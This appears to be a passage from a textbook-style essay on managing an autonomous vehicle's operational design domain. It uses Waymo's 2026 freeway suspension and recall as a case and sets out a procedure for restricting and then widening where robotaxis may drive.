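Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that three cars entered another construction zone in November, and that the next day one tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere and, on 19 November, filed another recall, for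 which it is still developing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the new filing, counts eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. The June software may still have helped, because Waymo had expanded its California service area in August (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026) and its cars may have passed many more construction zones. But the incidents show that whatever evidence supported the return to freeways was too weak.

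Before Waymo's robotaxis can return to freeways, the California DMV wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The evidence has to address the cause of the incidents, so a few weeks without another one wouldn't be enough.

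### A procedure for changing the domain

1. Narrow the ODD at once if the harm could be serious and the same conditions could return before anyone knows the cause. Exclude more than the exact conditions of the event, since nobody knows yet which of them mattered.
2. Check that a person or sensor can recognise the excluded condition in time, and that the vehicle can get out of it safely.
3. Record the restriction with the event behind it, the suspected cause, an owner, a review date and the evidence that would lift it.
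4. Find the cause, correct it and reopen every record and test that the correction affects.
5. Replay the event with the old system and the corrected one. The old system should fail and the corrected one should pass.
6. Test the corrected system in fresh conditions of the same kind.
7. Widen the ODD in stages, and decide beforehand which events would reverse each stage.

After the San Antonio incident, Waymo did the first step well. Because it owned every affected car, it could restrict all 3,791 on the same day, without waiting for the recall decision four days later. A manufacturer whose customers own the vehicles would find this harder.

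The absence of incidents during a restriction is not evidence that it can safely be lifted. An operator would need 59 independent encounters with floods, with no car entering the water, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 5% of the floods they meet. Cars parked in a depot add no encounters. Driving without passengers, as Waymo did in San Antonio, protects passengers but adds encounters only on days when streets flood.

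A restriction can therefore prevent the operator from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that Waymo needs data on these situations, which probably means a lot of driving or supervised manual driving. Testing on a flooded track and replaying recorded floods through the software would also help.

The next table shows what the delivery vehicle's operator would have to reopen after several possible changes.

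| Change (constructed example) | Records and tests to reopen |
|---|---|
| Close the steepest streets in wet weather | The approved map; traffic and pedestrians on the detours; how the vehicle knows that a street is wet |
| Begin braking at 60 m instead of 45 m on wet roads | Detection of people at 60 m, where they are only 28 pixels tall; distance tolerances; unnecessary braking |
| Fit tyres with more grip | The friction record and its 60 brake tests; wet-road speed limits; camera height |
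| Retrain the detector | All detection results, including those for conditions that haven't changed |
| Permit heavier rain | Detection and brake tests in it; the rain sensor's accuracy at higher readings; the share of alarms that are real |

The first row is included because even narrowing the ODD can create risk. If closing three steep streets sends forty trips a day past a school, the operator has replaced one hazard with another and should check which is worse.

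Correcting one behavior can also make another worse. Waymo's June software gave construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards. That was probably necessary, but Waymo could no longer rely on earlier tests of how the cars avoided those other hazards without checking that the results still held.

### Narrowing without correcting the cause

An operator under pressure may add a restriction after every accident, excluding first wet slopes, then wet cobbles, then wet leaves. The braking rule still assumes a dry road, so the next slippery surface could cause another collision. This is similar to excluding a tiny region of the domain around each test error.

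The operator can group restrictions by suspected cause, so that three restrictions for slippery roads appear as one unsolved problem. If a second event has the same cause, the operator should not widen the domain until someone has corrected that cause. At each review date, the restriction's owner should have to show progress on the cause, or propose making the restriction permanent and estimate how many deliveries that would lose. If nobody holds the review, the restriction must stay in force.

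It also helps to ask whether the proposed restriction would have prevented the previous event. A restriction based on weather alerts would not have prevented the Atlanta incident, because the flooding came before the alerts.

Some conditions, such as power cuts, call for a change to the system's response from the start, because an operator rarely knows when they will happen and so can't exclude them in advance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked streets. The company paused the service temporarily. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also announced a software update that would give the cars information about a power cut and let them cross intersections more decisively.

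The same is true of police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the November closed-lane recall, after a car obeyed an officer, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction and then had a collision. The company had already updated its software by then. Excluding every junction where an officer might appear would have excluded the whole city.

### Whether a narrower ODD is enough

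There is a good case for narrowing the ODD and leaving the software unchanged. An operator can restrict the ODD in hours and check the restriction with simple tests, while new software can take months and introduce new faults. Software fixes can also fail. NHTSA is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, and most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times. Some conditions are also not worth adding to the ODD. A small delivery vehicle, for example, doesn't need to drive through floods, because parcel deliveries can be delayed.

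Against this, a restriction leaves the cause in place, so it protects people only when the operator recognises the condition in time. Suppose that a fleet would meet 50 floods a year, and that a car enters 30% of the floods it meets. That is 15 entries. If alerts keep the cars away from 80% of the floods, they meet 10 and enter 3. If the operator instead corrects the response so that a car enters only 3% of floods, the fleet has 1.5 entries a year without any restriction. With both measures it has 0.3. (All these numbers are invented, and 80% may be generous for sudden storms.)

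A narrower ODD also has drawbacks for people outside the company. Smith called Waymo's pause responsible in the short term, but said that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. The more people depend on a service, the stronger the pressure to lift a restriction early. Koopman, who co-wrote the list of ODD conditions, told The New York Times that losing freeways is a real problem for Waymo's airport business. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes him as calling that business "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock".

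Whether a restriction is enough depends mostly on how well the system can recognise the boundary. A car can tell from its map whether the next turn leads onto a freeway, so a freeway ban can prevent these events while it lasts, even if the cars still can't recognise a closed lane. Flooding has no fixed boundary on a map, and a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day. Waymo's cars will sometimes meet floodwater whatever their approved ODD, so a narrower ODD can only supplement a correct response to it.
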